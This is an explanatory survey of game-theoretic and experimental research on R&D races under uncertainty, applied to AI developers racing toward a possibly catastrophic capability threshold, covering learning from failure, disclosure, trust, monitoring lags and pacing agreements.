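Suppose two developers think there is a 60 percent chance that success is possible. If it is, their combined effort produces it at a rate of 0.5 per year. If it isn't, no amount of effort will help. Three years of failure are certain if success is impossible, but have a probability of only e^(−0.5 × 3), or 0.22, if it is possible. Bayes' rule then gives the new belief:

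(0.6 × 0.22) / (0.6 × 0.22 + 0.4) = 0.25

The developers' estimate of the discovery rate falls with it, from 0.30 per year (0.6 × 0.5) to about 0.125.

A failure is stronger evidence when success would have been likely. If the rate had been 0.05 per year instead of 0.5, the same three years would have lowered the belief only from 0.60 to 0.56. In *Experimentation in Dynamic R&D Competition* (Dosis and Muthoo, 2019), firms start out 90 percent sure that a project is feasible. If each attempt at a feasible project has a 10 percent chance of success, twenty failures reduce that confidence to 52 percent. If the chance is 1 percent, they reduce it only to 88 percent. So a developer that expected to reach the threshold next year learns much more from a year without reaching it than one that expected to take several decades.

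### Effort in proportion to belief

Malueg and Tsutsui relied mostly on numerical simulations. Hussain, in *A R&D Race with Dual Uncertainties*, found an exact solution for a race in which the cost of effort rises with its square, as in the memoryless race, and the winner takes everything:

effort under doubt = belief that success is possible × effort if it were known to be possible

Firms therefore always put in less effort when they doubt that success is possible than when they know it is. But Hussain's comparison doesn't isolate the effect of uncertainty, because a 40 percent chance that success is impossible also lowers the average discovery rate by 40 percent. The comparison changes both how near firms expect discovery to be and how uncertain they are about it. According to his formula, firms that knew success was possible, but at 60 percent of the rate, would start with exactly the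 same effort as the doubtful firms.

From there, the two races differ only in how the firms respond to failure. Firms that know the rate of discovery learn nothing from a failure and have no reason to ease off, while firms that are unsure of it lower their estimate and their effort after each one. The table follows the example above and ignores discounting.

| Years without success | Belief if effort stays constant | Belief if effort follows belief | Effort as a share of starting effort |
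|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 100% |
| 1 | 0.48 | 0.49 | 81% |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.33 | 55% |
| 5 | 0.11 | 0.24 | 39% |
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.13 | 22% |

As firms become more pessimistic, they work less and so learn less from failing, which slows the growth of their pessimism. After ten years they still think there is a 13 percent chance that success is possible. If they had kept up their original effort, they would put the chance at 1 percent.

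If the average discovery rate is held fixed, uncertainty makes no difference to the start of this race and slows down the rest. The average wait can't be held fixed in this example, because any chance that success is impossible makes it infinite, but it can be when both possible rates are above zero. In the earlier case, a developer working at an effort of 1 would need either two or eighteen years on average, with even odds. Suppose now that neither developer finds out which. Without discounting, each starts with 2.8 times the effort it would choose if it knew that the average was ten years. Continued failure makes the longer wait more likely, so each developer reduces its effort, which falls below the known-average level after about two years and four months. By then, 58 percent of such races are over, so uncertainty still speeds up most of them, though learning from failure weakens the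 effect.

### Giving up, and sometimes speeding up

Like the developers in the step race, the firms in Hussain's model never quit. He points out that firms in Malueg and Tsutsui's model quit at a definite time only because they also pay a fixed running cost.

For example, suppose each developer contributes half of the combined rate of 0.5 and pays 1 per year to stay in the race for a prize of 10. Staying is worth the cost only while a developer's belief that success is possible is above 0.4, since 0.4 × 0.25 × 10 = 1. At constant effort, both developers reach that point after about 19 months and leave. Even if success is possible, there is a 44 percent chance that they leave before achieving it.

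Effort can also rise for a time under doubt. In Hussain's model, firms discount their future costs but not the prize, so research becomes cheaper relative to the prize the longer they put it off. This pushes effort up over time while failure pushes it down. Effort rises as long as

discount rate > belief that success is impossible × combined success rate if it is possible

In the first example, the right side is 0.4 × 0.5, or 0.2, which is above the discount rate of 5 percent, so effort falls from the start. If the firms had been 95 percent sure that success was possible, the right side would have been only 0.025, and effort would have risen before falling. In the long run, effort settles at a steady level that doesn't depend on the firms' initial beliefs.

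Effort lasts because Hussain has firms discount their costs but not the prize. If they discounted both, effort would be constant when success was known to be possible and would gradually fall towards zero when that was in doubt.

Hussain's example is cold fusion. In 1989 Stanley Pons and Martin Fleischmann announced that they had produced energy from fusion at room temperature. Many laboratories tried to repeat the experiment, most failed, and research shrank to a small group of believers. The decline fits a model of growing pessimism. The initial rush fits less well, because it followed a claim of success, while effort in Hussain's model rises without any news.

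### More rivals, faster pessimism

Malueg and Tsutsui found that, for any given belief about how fast discovery will come, additional rivals tend to make each firm work harder. But more firms also produce more failures, which lower firms' expectations faster. Malueg and Tsutsui therefore couldn't say in general whether extra competitors raise or lower a firm's effort over time.

Hussain's formula shows how quickly the effect can reverse. With five firms instead of two, each starts with a third more effort. But if the two firms would have started at a combined rate of 0.5, again without discounting, then after seven months each of the five is working less than each of the two would have been. With an unlimited number of firms, the race would end instantly, because if nobody succeeded immediately, everyone would conclude that success was impossible.

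In Hussain's solution, each firm's long-run effort is inversely proportional to the number of firms, so their combined effort, which determines the chance of discovery, is the same whether there are two or twenty. His conclusion that rivalry dampens innovation in the long run is therefore true of each firm's effort but not of the total.

Doubt about whether success is possible can also keep firms out of the race. In Hussain's model, with a prize of 10 and an entry cost of 1, five firms would enter if they knew that success was possible, but only three if they thought there was a 60 percent chance that it was. A lower discovery rate would not deter any of them, because the value of taking part in the model doesn't depend on how fast discovery comes.

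### Waiting for results

The discussion so far has assumed that a failure is visible as soon as it happens. In *Racing with a rearview mirror*, Klein, Marlats and Ménager (2026) consider research whose results arrive late. Many investors act one after another, and each decides once how much to put into an innovation that may be impossible. The first to succeed takes the prize. Each investor has to consider both the chance that the innovation is possible and the chance that an earlier investor has already succeeded but doesn't know it yet.

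Without a delay, investors commit everything they have until their belief that success is possible falls to a certain level, and then research stops for good. With a long enough delay, it stops and starts again. One of Klein and colleagues' examples has a prize of 1, a cost of 0.2 for a full investment, a success rate of 0.7 and a delay of one unit of time, which could be a year. Investors initially put the chance that success is possible at 40 percent. They invest fully for just under six months, then stop because too many results are still on the way, although they have seen no failures. When the first results are due and no success has appeared, the danger of being too late starts to shrink and investment resumes at 40 percent of its original level. After a second break, it restarts at 13 percent.

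Breaks occur in this example only if the initial belief is below 58 percent, and below 29 percent nobody invests. Investors who start out more confident keep investing but gradually reduce the amount. Klein and colleagues find that the breaks can still occur when nobody knows how long the delay is. The breaks disappear if the cost of investing rises more and more steeply with the amount, as it does in Hussain's model, but investment can still fall and rise again.

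Research in a race can therefore pause and resume without any agreement between the rivals, and a pause need not mean that they have lost hope. A single agency funding all the research would also vary its spending, to avoid paying for work that earlier investments might already have made unnecessary.

Pessimism also reduces competition. Klein and colleagues mention Didier Queloz, who began his doctoral research on planets outside the solar system in 1992. Astronomers had searched for a decade and found nothing, which made success look less likely but also discouraged many rivals. Three years later, he and Michel Mayor announced that they had found such a planet.

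### What a rival's exit reveals

Firms often have private reasons for optimism or pessimism. *Competitive Experimentation with Private Information* (Moscarini and Squintani, 2007) models two firms that each receive an early indication of how promising a project is and keep it secret. Both then spend at a fixed rate until one of them succeeds or leaves for good.

Each firm becomes more pessimistic the longer it goes without a discovery, but is somewhat reassured if its rival is still in the race. A rival with discouraging information would have left already, so the longer it stays, the more promising its information must have been. As a result, two firms with mediocre information can keep each other in the race.

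When one competitor leaves the race, the other can work out what its rival knew, which is more discouraging than it had assumed. If its own information was similar, it leaves immediately and regrets not leaving sooner, which Moscarini and Squintani call a "survivor's curse". If its own information was much better, it continues alone.

Firms in such a race may show little pessimism until one quits and the other follows. Private information does not always prolong research, because when the firms' indications are far apart, the one with the worse indication quits earlier than it would if they had shared what they knew. Moscarini and Squintani conclude that secrecy slows innovation on average from the point of view of a sufficiently impatient society.

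*Fighting for Lemons* describes a related effect in contests with several stages. A contestant that loses a stage learns that its rival thinks the prize is valuable, which can offset the discouragement of falling behind. Total effort is therefore higher than if everyone had the same information.

### A rival's success as good news

In a race without luck, a follower that is slightly behind may as well quit. Choi (1991), in *Dynamic R&D Competition under "Hazard Rate" Uncertainty*, showed that the follower may have reason to continue when nobody knows the discovery rate. A rival that completes an intermediate stage is harder to beat, but its success also shows that the stage can be completed, which can encourage the follower.

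Dosis and Muthoo work out when a follower stays in the race. Two firms have to pass two stages, and the first to pass both takes the whole prize. In every period, each can pay a cost c for a chance p of passing its current stage, provided that the project is feasible. As soon as one firm passes the first stage, both know that it is. The firm left behind continues only if

prize > 2c / (p(2 − p)) + 2c / (p(1 − p))

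With c = 1 and p = 0.1, the follower stays in the race only if the prize is worth more than about 33 periods of research. Below that, the rival's lead matters more than the good news.

Even a follower that stays in the race is not always better off. The next table uses Dosis and Muthoo's equations with a prize of 40, and assumes that both firms work at full effort until their belief falls to about 44 percent, when they give up.

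| Belief that the project is feasible | Firm's expected payoff before its rival passes the first stage | Expected payoff afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.2 | 1.7 |
| 60% | 0.8 | 1.7 |
| 70% | 1.8 | 1.7 |
| 90% | 4.7 | 1.7 |
| 100% | 7.1 | 1.7 |

A firm gains from its rival's success if its belief was below about 70 percent, because the success removes serious doubts. Above that level, the firm had little left to learn, and the success mainly leaves it behind. So the encouragement from a rival's success outweighs the discouragement of falling behind when the prize is large enough to justify catching up and the firms were doubtful beforehand.

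News of a partial success can set off a sudden burst of effort after years of failure, even though nobody has reached the final goal. This happened in the search for new superconductors, materials that carry electricity without resistance. Dosis and Muthoo recount that in 1986 Georg Bednorz and Alex Müller announced superconductivity in a ceramic at 35 degrees above absolute zero, which had seemed impossible. Another team soon reported a material that worked at about 90 degrees, and hundreds of physicists joined the search.

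The prospect of such news can make firms put less effort into research before it arrives. If a follower can profit from a rival's discovery, each firm would rather let the other do the early research. Choi noted that firms might all wait for somebody else to enter, and that a firm that had dropped out could return after a rival succeeded. His model does not allow firms to return, but Dosis and Muthoo's does.

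In their model, a larger prize also does not always make the race faster, even when the winner takes all of it. With the same costs and chances as before, raising the prize from 32 to 33 makes the firms give up on the first stage sooner, at a belief of 57 percent instead of 45 percent. This happens because the first firm to pass the stage has the rest of the race to itself when the prize is 32, but at 33 its rival stays and competes, which makes passing first worth less.

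### Success that nobody announces

Choi's encouraging effect occurs only if the rival learns of the firm's success. In *Dynamic R&D Competition under Uncertainty and Strategic Disclosure*, a firm can keep a first-stage success secret and can leave the race without its rival noticing. Announcing the success earns the firm an immediate reward but also lets the rival start on the second stage.

A firm that succeeds early announces it, because its rival still has plenty of time to make the same discovery and claim a share of the reward. A firm that succeeds later keeps quiet, because its rival is close to giving up and an announcement would keep it in the race. If neither firm has succeeded after a certain time, both give up.

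In the later part of the race, a rival's success no longer encourages anyone, and its silence is harder to interpret. A quiet rival may have failed, which suggests that the stage is impossible, or it may have succeeded, which means that a success now would bring only half the reward. Because a firm can't treat silence as a definite failure, it is less pessimistic about feasibility than it would be if it could see every result. But the chance that the rival has already succeeded makes staying in the race less attractive.

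The cost of research determines which of these matters more. In the paper's main example, a solvable first stage takes one firm one unit of time on average, the two rewards add up to 1.2, and the firms are initially 80 percent sure that the stage can be solved. If research costs 0.8 per unit of time, the two firms give up after 0.29 units each, or 0.59 in total, while a single firm would continue for 0.69. If research costs only 0.2, the two firms put in a total of 3.07 units before giving up, slightly more than a single firm's 3.00. In general, if half the combined reward multiplied by the success rate is less than the cost, two rivals spend less total time on research before giving up than a single firm would.

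Dosis and Muthoo suggest a different reason for secrecy. In their model, a firm would want to announce an intermediate success when the prize is small, to make its rival quit, and to hide it when the prize is large, because its rival would keep competing. A contest's sponsor must also choose how much to tell contestants. In *Designing Dynamic Contests*, Bimpikis, Ehsani and Mostagir point out that news of others' progress can reduce doubts that a project is feasible but can also discourage those who are behind.

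### When would AI developers become pessimistic?

The argument that failure slows a race holds only if developers can recognise failure. In most of these models they easily can, because research produces either the discovery or nothing. AI research, however, also produces more capable systems along the way. A developer that improves its systems every year without reaching the threshold has failed in Malueg and Tsutsui's sense, but it may well feel that it is getting closer.

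Whether that feeling is justified depends on how likely the same progress would be if the threshold were out of reach. The developers in the earlier example gave success a 60 percent chance, with a rate of 0.5 per year if it was possible. Suppose their systems also improve noticeably in each of the three years, and they think such a year has a 90 percent probability if the threshold is within reach and 50 percent if it is not. The three good years multiply the odds that it is within reach by 5.8, while the failure to cross it multiplies them by 0.22. Their belief that it is within reach rises to 66 percent, whereas the failure alone would have lowered it to 25 percent.

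If good years are almost as common when the threshold is out of reach, say 80 percent, the same record leaves the belief at 32 percent. So the same improvements could change two developers' confidence in opposite directions. A developer that thinks current methods would have stalled by now if they were a dead end becomes more confident and works harder, while one that thinks they could keep improving for years without ever sustaining their own acceleration becomes less confident.

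Hussain recognized that using a single measure of success was a limitation, and suggested that firms might make progress in one dimension and fail in others, so that their pessimism would depend on their overall record. That seems closer to AI, where systems have become much better at carrying out research tasks than at choosing which ones to pursue.

Developers also don't see all of each other's failures. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* assumes that rivals can observe an AI firm's internal capabilities only after a delay, once the firm deploys them. If each of the two developers in the first example learned only from its own work, three years of failure would lower its belief to 41 percent instead of 25 percent. It might also not notice that its rival had given up. *Private Information Acquisition and Preemption* (2022) describes how a company that misses a competitor's silent exit can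 carry on with a project bound to fail.

Developers can more easily see that a rival is still spending heavily. In Moscarini and Squintani's model this would be encouraging, because firms stay in the race only if they have reason to expect the prize. An AI developer may also stay because its current products make money, so its spending is weaker evidence of what it privately thinks of the threshold. For the same reason, a developer that lost faith in the threshold might not cut its research very much, unlike the firms in Hussain's model, which have nothing to gain except the final prize.

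The argument would apply much better if progress stalled in public. If everyone could see that several expensive new models had brought little improvement, developers would learn from each other's failures as well as their own, and those that had expected the threshold soonest would have to revise their beliefs the most. One developer's withdrawal might then lead others to withdraw. But a single success could reverse the decline, especially after years of doubt, if rivals heard about it and still thought they could catch up.

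## A race whose finish line may be a disaster

A developer hoping to reach the threshold has reason to be discouraged by each year without success. If crossing it would ruin everyone, each such year is fortunate, and the developer's main decision is when to stop. RAND's game includes disaster only as a fixed penalty for haste. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh make disaster depend on how far the technology has advanced.

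In the model, two firms advance at the same steady speed until they stop, and a firm that stops can never resume. Each firm's profit rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's. Whenever the leading firm advances, it risks a disaster that ends both firms' profits. The danger ends once both have stopped. Because the speed is fixed, racing harder means stopping later and accepting a greater risk of disaster.

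### From a hidden threshold to a disaster rate

The model itself contains only a disaster rate that depends on the level of technology, but any belief about where a hidden threshold lies implies such a rate:

disaster rate at x = (chance, per unit of technology, that the threshold lies just beyond x) / (chance that it lies anywhere beyond x)

The division is needed because firms that have safely reached x know they haven't passed the threshold. The next table compares three beliefs, each with an average threshold of 50.

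| Belief about the threshold | Rate at the start | Rate at 50 | Rate at 90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known to be at 50 | 0 | Certain disaster | – |
| Equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100 | 1% per unit | 2% per unit | 10% per unit |
| Exponential, with an average of 50 | 2% per unit | 2% per unit | 2% per unit |

With the even spread, the rate rises because each safe step leaves fewer places where the threshold could be. If the firms reach 90 safely, the threshold must be in the last ten units. With the exponential belief, the average distance left to the threshold is always 50, however far the firms have come, just as the chance of success never changes in a memoryless race.

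### When to stop

A firm that stops keeps earning profits at its current level. One more unit of progress would raise all its later profits by some percentage but might destroy them all. If its rival stays put, the firm should continue as long as

proportional gain in profit from one more unit > disaster rate

If the gain is 2.5 percent and the disaster rate is 2 percent, the firm continues. How heavily it discounts the future doesn't affect this decision, because the gain and the loss are both fractions of the same stream of profits.

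Competition raises the gain from advancing alone. Suppose each unit of progress makes a firm's product worth 1.25 percent more. If two firms are level and only one advances by a unit, it also wins enough customers from its rival to gain another 1.25 percent, for a total of 2.5 percent. If both advance, neither wins customers from the other, and each gains only 1.25 percent. The table applies Fudenberg and Koh's conditions to this invented market.

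| Belief about the threshold | Where the firms would stop if they decided together | How far the leading firm goes when they compete |
|---|---|---|
| Known to be at 50 | Just before 50 | Just before 50 |
| Evenly spread from 0 to 100 | 20 | Between 46 and 60 |
| Exponential, with an average of 50 | At the start | At least 34, perhaps without limit |

The upper limit is the point at which a firm would stop if it believed its rival was about to stop too. With the even spread, that point is 60, where the disaster rate reaches 2.5 percent. A firm that stops there knows its rival will see this and stop too, having no reason to continue alone, so neither firm goes further for fear of being left behind.

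The lower limit is where a firm would stop if its rival had made no progress. By then the firm has most of the customers, so further progress wins fewer new ones. In equilibrium, the firms either stop together at the upper limit or stop at different times, with the leading firm below that limit.

The upper limit depends on the proportional growth in profit, not the absolute growth. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, where better technology lowers production costs, a larger market makes the firms stop earlier because they already have good margins and gain proportionally less from cutting costs further.

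### Why a known threshold is safer

If both firms know that the threshold is at 50, they can advance at full speed to just below it and stop. No gain in market share is worth certain ruin, so competition doesn't make them go any further than they would have gone together. (Fudenberg and Koh's formulas assume a disaster rate that rises smoothly, so this is an extreme case that they do not treat.)

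Uncertainty has opposite effects on firms that decide together and firms that compete. With the even spread, firms that decided together would stop at 20, well before the threshold's average location, and face a 20 percent chance of disaster. Competing firms would go to between 46 and 60 and face a 46 to 60 percent chance of disaster. With the exponential belief, firms that decided together would not start at all, while competing firms might continue indefinitely.

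Competition doesn't always push firms past 50. If a lead is worth less, so that a firm moving alone gains only 1.5 percent per unit, the firms stop by 33 with the even spread and at the start with the exponential belief. For both beliefs, when the gain is below 2 percent per unit, uncertainty about a threshold that averages 50 makes rivals stop earlier than they would if they knew it was at 50, but when the gain is above 2 percent, the same uncertainty can take them further.

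A reliable measurement of where the threshold lies would help these firms a great deal. If it were equally likely to be anywhere in its range and they learned its location in time, they would advance to 50 on average without crossing it. Experimenters have also studied how groups behave when they are unsure where a danger threshold lies.

Some reasonable beliefs don't fit the model, because Fudenberg and Koh assume that the disaster rate never falls as technology advances. Suppose the technology is equally likely to be fragile, with an exponential threshold averaging 10, or robust, with one averaging 90. The overall average is still 50, but the disaster rate starts at 5.6 percent and falls as the firms survive, because survival suggests that the technology is robust. After 19 units the rate is below 2.5 percent. A firm that gains 2.5 percent per unit might refuse to start, yet see no reason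 to stop after coming that far. AI developers who take each uneventful model release as evidence of safety reason this way.

### When news of a stop travels slowly

In the cases so far, each firm sees immediately when its rival stops. If there is a delay before its rival finds out, the firm that stops first loses customers in the meantime and is still exposed to disaster. Fudenberg and Koh let the delay vary randomly around a known average.

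In their main example, a firm's own progress raises its profit at a rate of 0.5 per period, its rival's progress lowers it at 0.25, and the discount rate is 0.1. The disaster rate is 1, so disaster comes after one period on average. If a period is a year, stopping together is worth 10 times current yearly profit to each firm, racing until disaster is worth 1.18 times, and stopping while the rival carries on forever is worth only 0.74 times.

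Racing forever becomes an equilibrium if the average delay is too long. The longest delay that rules it out is

(disaster rate − gain from own progress + loss from rival's progress) / (discount rate × gain from own progress)

In the example, the longest delay in news that the firms can tolerate is 0.75/0.05, or 15 years. The limit is this long because the danger is extreme and the firms are patient. If the disaster rate were 0.6 and the discount rate 0.3, the limit would be 2.3 years. Even with a longer delay, there are other equilibria in which both firms stop.

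If the firms get news of each other faster, they always stop eventually, but each would rather stop second. This creates a war of attrition, in which both may go past the point where they would have stopped if they could see each other clearly. The delay in detection limits how much a firm can gain by holding out, while the harm to both from racing on does not shrink. So when detection is fast, the extra distance they race is at most roughly proportional to the average delay.

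### Three zones of trust

Doubt about whether a rival will ever stop can be worse than news that arrives slowly. Fudenberg and Koh call a firm that never stops, whatever happens, "crazy", but a developer that didn't believe in the danger would behave the same way. Developers have more room to disagree about the danger when the threshold is hidden than when it is known.

The level of trust is the probability a firm assigns to its rival being rational. The next table uses their formulas, with an average detection delay of two years. The first column of figures is for their main example, and the second is for the milder danger and less patient firms.

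| Trust | What can happen | Disaster rate 1, discount rate 0.1 | Disaster rate 0.6, discount rate 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Firms always race until disaster | Below 9% | Below 64% |
| Medium | Rational firms may stop at once or race until disaster | 9% to 17% | 64% to 90% |
| High | Stopping first is worth the risk if the rival would otherwise keep racing | Above 17% | Above 90% |

When trust is low, a firm that stops runs too high a risk that its rival won't follow. Medium trust is enough for rational firms to stop together at an agreed moment, but not for either to stop first. When trust is high, they may still race for a while because each hopes the other will stop first, but they are unlikely to race forever. In the main example, if each firm thinks there is a 50 percent chance that the other is rational, two rational firms race until disaster at most about 4 percent of the time.

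The two columns differ so much because the firms have more to lose in the first. There, stopping together is worth more than eight times as much as racing until disaster, so even a small chance that the rival is rational makes stopping attractive. In the second column it is worth only about twice as much. A developer that cares mostly about the near future, or thinks the danger is moderate, therefore needs to trust its rival far more before stopping becomes attractive.

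Faster detection can make things worse before it makes them better. Suppose trust is about 8 percent in the main example.

- If detection takes more than 2.3 years on average, rational firms can agree to stop at the same moment.
- If it takes between about seven months and 2.3 years, they always race until disaster. News now travels fast enough for each firm to keep racing and wait for proof that the other has stopped, so the agreement collapses.
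- If it takes less than about seven months, a firm can afford to stop first, because a rational rival will soon notice and follow.

A modest improvement in monitoring could therefore undermine an agreement that firms had kept because they trusted each other. Even with immediate detection, firms still need some trust. In the main example, they race until disaster if each thinks there is less than about a 5 percent chance that its rival is rational.

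### Danger that outlasts the race

In *Racing to Ruin*, stopping ends the danger. A powerful AI system might remain dangerous even if nobody built a better one. When Fudenberg and Koh allow for this, a firm that expects its rival to stop continues as long as

proportional gain in profit > increase in the disaster rate / (discount rate + current disaster rate)

The firm is now restrained by how fast the danger is growing, rather than by how great it already is. Suppose the discount rate is 5 percent a year and each unit of progress adds 0.15 percentage points to the yearly disaster rate. If the disaster rate is now 1 percent, the firm stops unless it gains more than 2.5 percent per unit. If the disaster rate is already 7 percent, a gain of 1.25 percent per unit is enough to keep it going. Fudenberg and Koh describe this as having "nothing left to lose", because the firm's future profits are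 already so uncertain that a little more risk makes little difference.

They also suggest that if firms could resume after stopping, threats to resume could support either a longer race or an earlier stop. In their later paper, *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, firms can slow down, pause and resume whenever they like. The paper replaces the hidden threshold with a known safety line that rises steadily as safety research advances. Disaster can strike only while the leading firm is above the line, but then it may strike at any time, even during a pause.

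Suppose a year at full speed raises a firm's profit by about 10 percent, a year of full-speed progress by its rival lowers it by about 6 percent, and the safety line rises at half the firms' top speed. If both firms keep to the line, their profits grow by 2 percent a year without danger. If both race, profits grow by 4 percent but the firms face a disaster rate, which we can take to be constant above the line. Fudenberg and Koh's conditions give three cases:

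- Below 2 percent a year, the danger is too small to justify the lost growth, and firms at the line will not keep pacing along it.
- Between 2 and 5 percent, both racing and pacing are equilibria. Pacing together is better for both firms, but one that slows down while its rival keeps racing loses 5 percent of growth a year, which is more than the danger it avoids.
- Above 5 percent, slowing down makes sense for a time even against a rival that always races, and a permanent race by both is no longer an equilibrium if each can see what the other does.

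Faster safety research makes pacing easier. If the line rises at 80 percent of the firms' top speed, the two limits fall to 0.8 and 2 percent. But a leader already far above the line may keep racing, because the danger would continue throughout the long pause needed for the line to catch up. In this model, an agreement to slow down has to come before the leader gets too far above the line.

Knowing where the line is therefore isn't enough to stop a race when crossing it brings only a risk of disaster. Developers who didn't know where the line was would find it even harder to pace themselves, because they couldn't tell whether a given speed was safe.

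### The gap between internal and public models

Fudenberg and Koh add a lag before rivals can see a company's internal progress. The length of the lag matters only when the danger is intermediate. If the danger is low, pacing fails even with a very short lag, and if it is high enough, pacing can survive any lag.

In the example above, firms facing a disaster rate of 2.1 percent a year can sustain pacing only if the lag is at most about 13 months. At 2.5 percent, the limit is 5.6 years. When the danger is barely great enough to make pacing worthwhile, even a small secret lead is tempting. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that independent evaluators working inside the companies, such as METR, could shorten the lag.

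In this model, a shorter lag never makes pacing harder, whereas in *Racing to Ruin* faster news could break an agreement to stop. Firms in *Racing to Ruin* doubt that their rivals are rational and cannot resume once they have stopped, so they gain by waiting for proof. Here, firms have no such doubts and can go back to racing as soon as they see a rival break the agreement. All firms racing also remains an equilibrium whatever the lag, because a firm that expects its rival to race, and cannot influence it in time, may see no point in slowing down.

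### How a contest and a shared risk add up

Gan uses a model of three AI labs to separate how much of the rush comes from rivals wanting to win and how much comes from each ignoring the danger it creates for the others. The model has no uncertainty about timing, but it gives an idea of how strongly the two reinforce each other.

In the model, slowing down helps because it gives safety research time to make later systems less dangerous. A year of safety work at the normal level cuts the danger at every later stage to 36 percent of what it would have been. Gan asks how much one more month of delay must reduce the total risk for a lab to accept the delay. That risk is cumulative, so a reduction of 1 percent doesn't lower the chance of catastrophe by a full percentage point.

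| What the labs take into account | Risk reduction needed to accept a month's delay | Computing power used for research | Months to the finish | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A prize for speed, and a third of the risk each creates | 8.3% | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| A prize for speed, and all the risk each creates | 2.75% | 3.1% | 37 | 33% |
| No prize for speed, and a third of the risk each creates | 0.75% | 0.33% | 55 | 12% |
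| A common rule that maximises the labs' joint payoff | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |

The 0.25 percent in the last row is the monthly discount rate, which is the only loss from delay when the labs act together. A lab that also competes for the prize needs another 2.5 percent. If it ignores the two-thirds of its risk that falls on the other two labs, it needs three times the total. Competing for the prize and ignoring the risk to others each lead to little research alone, but together they lead the labs to devote half of all computing power to it.

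The share of the danger due to the contest therefore depends on whether the contest is removed before or after the labs start to count all the risk. Removing it before closes 91 percent of the gap in catastrophe risk between the race and the common rule, while removing it after closes only 39 percent. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent instead of 75, these figures fall to 69 and 20 percent, and the shared risk explains more of the gap than the contest does, averaged over the two orders.

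The research shares look extreme partly because available computing power doubles every six months. A lab that halves its research share from 50 to 25 percent arrives after 22 months instead of 18, so a long delay requires a very large cut. One lab acting alone achieves much less than a common rule. If it cuts its share to 0.06 percent, the other two labs reduce theirs only to 35 percent, and the chance of catastrophe is still 57 percent.

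Labs also respond to better safety by racing harder. If every lab must spend 25 percent of its computing power on safety instead of 5, development is less dangerous, but each lab could still lose the prize to a faster rival. Each lab therefore puts all of the remaining 75 percent into research. The chance of catastrophe falls to 54 percent, compared with 4 percent if a common rule also limited speed.

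These figures describe a scenario, not a forecast. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 percent from an illustration by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The benefit of delay is also an assumption. If safety research taught the labs nothing, slowing down would only prolong their exposure to danger, and even a common rule would not slow them. If the full-speed race lasted less than about 13 months, the labs would not choose the 50 percent research share assumed in the model, however strong the contest. Slowing down would then add so much danger that they would do better to choose a very low share or the highest possible one.

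### If crossing also brings the prize

No developer in these models wins a prize for crossing a hidden threshold. Profits in Fudenberg and Koh's models grow smoothly with technology, and Gan's labs compete for a prize at a finish line they can see. Recursive self-improvement might bring either victory or disaster at the same unknown point, and nobody would know beforehand which.

A small addition to *Racing to Ruin* shows how much this matters. Suppose that the first firm to cross the threshold has a one-in-four chance of winning a prize and otherwise causes the disaster. The rival gets nothing in either case. For a firm whose rival stays put, the gain from one more unit is then

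proportional gain in profit + threshold rate × (prize ÷ 4 − 1)

The threshold rate is the chance of crossing the threshold per unit, and the prize is a multiple of the firm's present value, meaning what it is worth if it stops now. With the evenly spread threshold and a profit gain of 2.5 percent, a firm stops at 60 if there is no prize and at 80 if the prize is twice its present value. If the prize is more than four times that value, the firm never stops. Each step then makes the next one more attractive because the threshold is more likely to be close, which is a reason for caution when the prize is small or absent.

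A rival that keeps racing makes stopping even less attractive. If a firm stops, it loses everything when the rival crosses the finish line, whether the rival wins the prize or causes the disaster. If it keeps pace with the rival, it is just as likely to lose its present business, but it has an even chance of being the one that crosses. The disaster would hurt it equally either way, so its decision depends only on the prize and the profits.

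*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about a race to AGI in which the winner gets a large prize and the others get little. Because a catastrophe would harm all the firms equally, that harm cancels out when each decides whether to move first. The paper identifies a "suicide region" in which competition makes firms invest and deploy as fast as possible even though they expect to end up worse off. Verification slows such a race during development but makes it less stable in the final stage, when a firm might break away to take the prize.

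In Fudenberg and Koh's models, firms can stop because they have profitable businesses to protect and a rival that may stop too. An AI developer might be in that position for years, but no longer be in it once the possible prize grows large enough. The models also assume that both firms agree on how dangerous the technology is. If the firms disagreed, the more optimistic one would probably determine how far the technology advanced, since the more cautious one could stop only itself.

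## Laboratory experiments with races of unknown length

In a laboratory race, the experimenter decides how far away the finish is and how much the players know about it, so an experiment could make players less certain about the distance without changing its average. Only one of the experiments below does this, and its finish line brings disaster rather than a prize. The others test parts of the race models, such as how followers behave and whether doubt about success makes people give up.

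### When the race may end after any round

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* reports an experiment in which 340 people recruited online raced in pairs, each playing a technology company. In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development. Safe moved a player forward one step, while Unsafe moved them one and a half and immediately earned them more points. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2. But a winner who had always chosen Unsafe had a 10, 60 or 90 percent chance of losing everything, depending on the treatment, and choosing Unsafe half the time halved that risk.

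Players knew that the race would last at least five rounds and that it had a 20 percent chance of ending after each round from the fifth onwards. (The instructions gave the average length as ten rounds, though the correct figure is nine.) On average, the race would continue for four rounds after the fifth, the same as in RAND's game with a 20 percent arrival chance.

After the first round, people chose Unsafe 64 percent of the time when the maximum risk was 10 percent, and 56 percent of the time when it was 60 or 90 percent. The experimenters had predicted that a 90 percent risk would deter people more than a 60 percent risk, but the higher risk made no difference. Players' taste for gambling, measured beforehand, did not predict their choices either. The gap between the 10 percent treatment and the others is harder to interpret because the experimenters added that treatment later, with a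 different mix of nationalities.

By this reference's own calculation, two players who always chose Safe for nine rounds at the highest risk would each expect 59 points, while two who always chose Unsafe would each expect about 7. A player who stayed Safe against an always-Unsafe rival would expect only about 5. As in the RAND game with a large shared cost, players do much better if both hold back than if both rush, but each needs to trust the other.

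The best predictor of an Unsafe choice was the rival's previous choice. If a player had just chosen Safe, the odds of switching to Unsafe were about 80 percent higher when the rival had chosen Unsafe. The evidence for an effect of falling behind is weaker than the title suggests. After both players had chosen Safe, each step a player was behind raised the odds of that player choosing Unsafe by about a third. This result was barely statistically significant, and it was no longer significant when the analysis excluded players' first-round choices. After a player had chosen Unsafe, the estimated effect was reversed, and players who were further ahead were more likely to choose Unsafe again.

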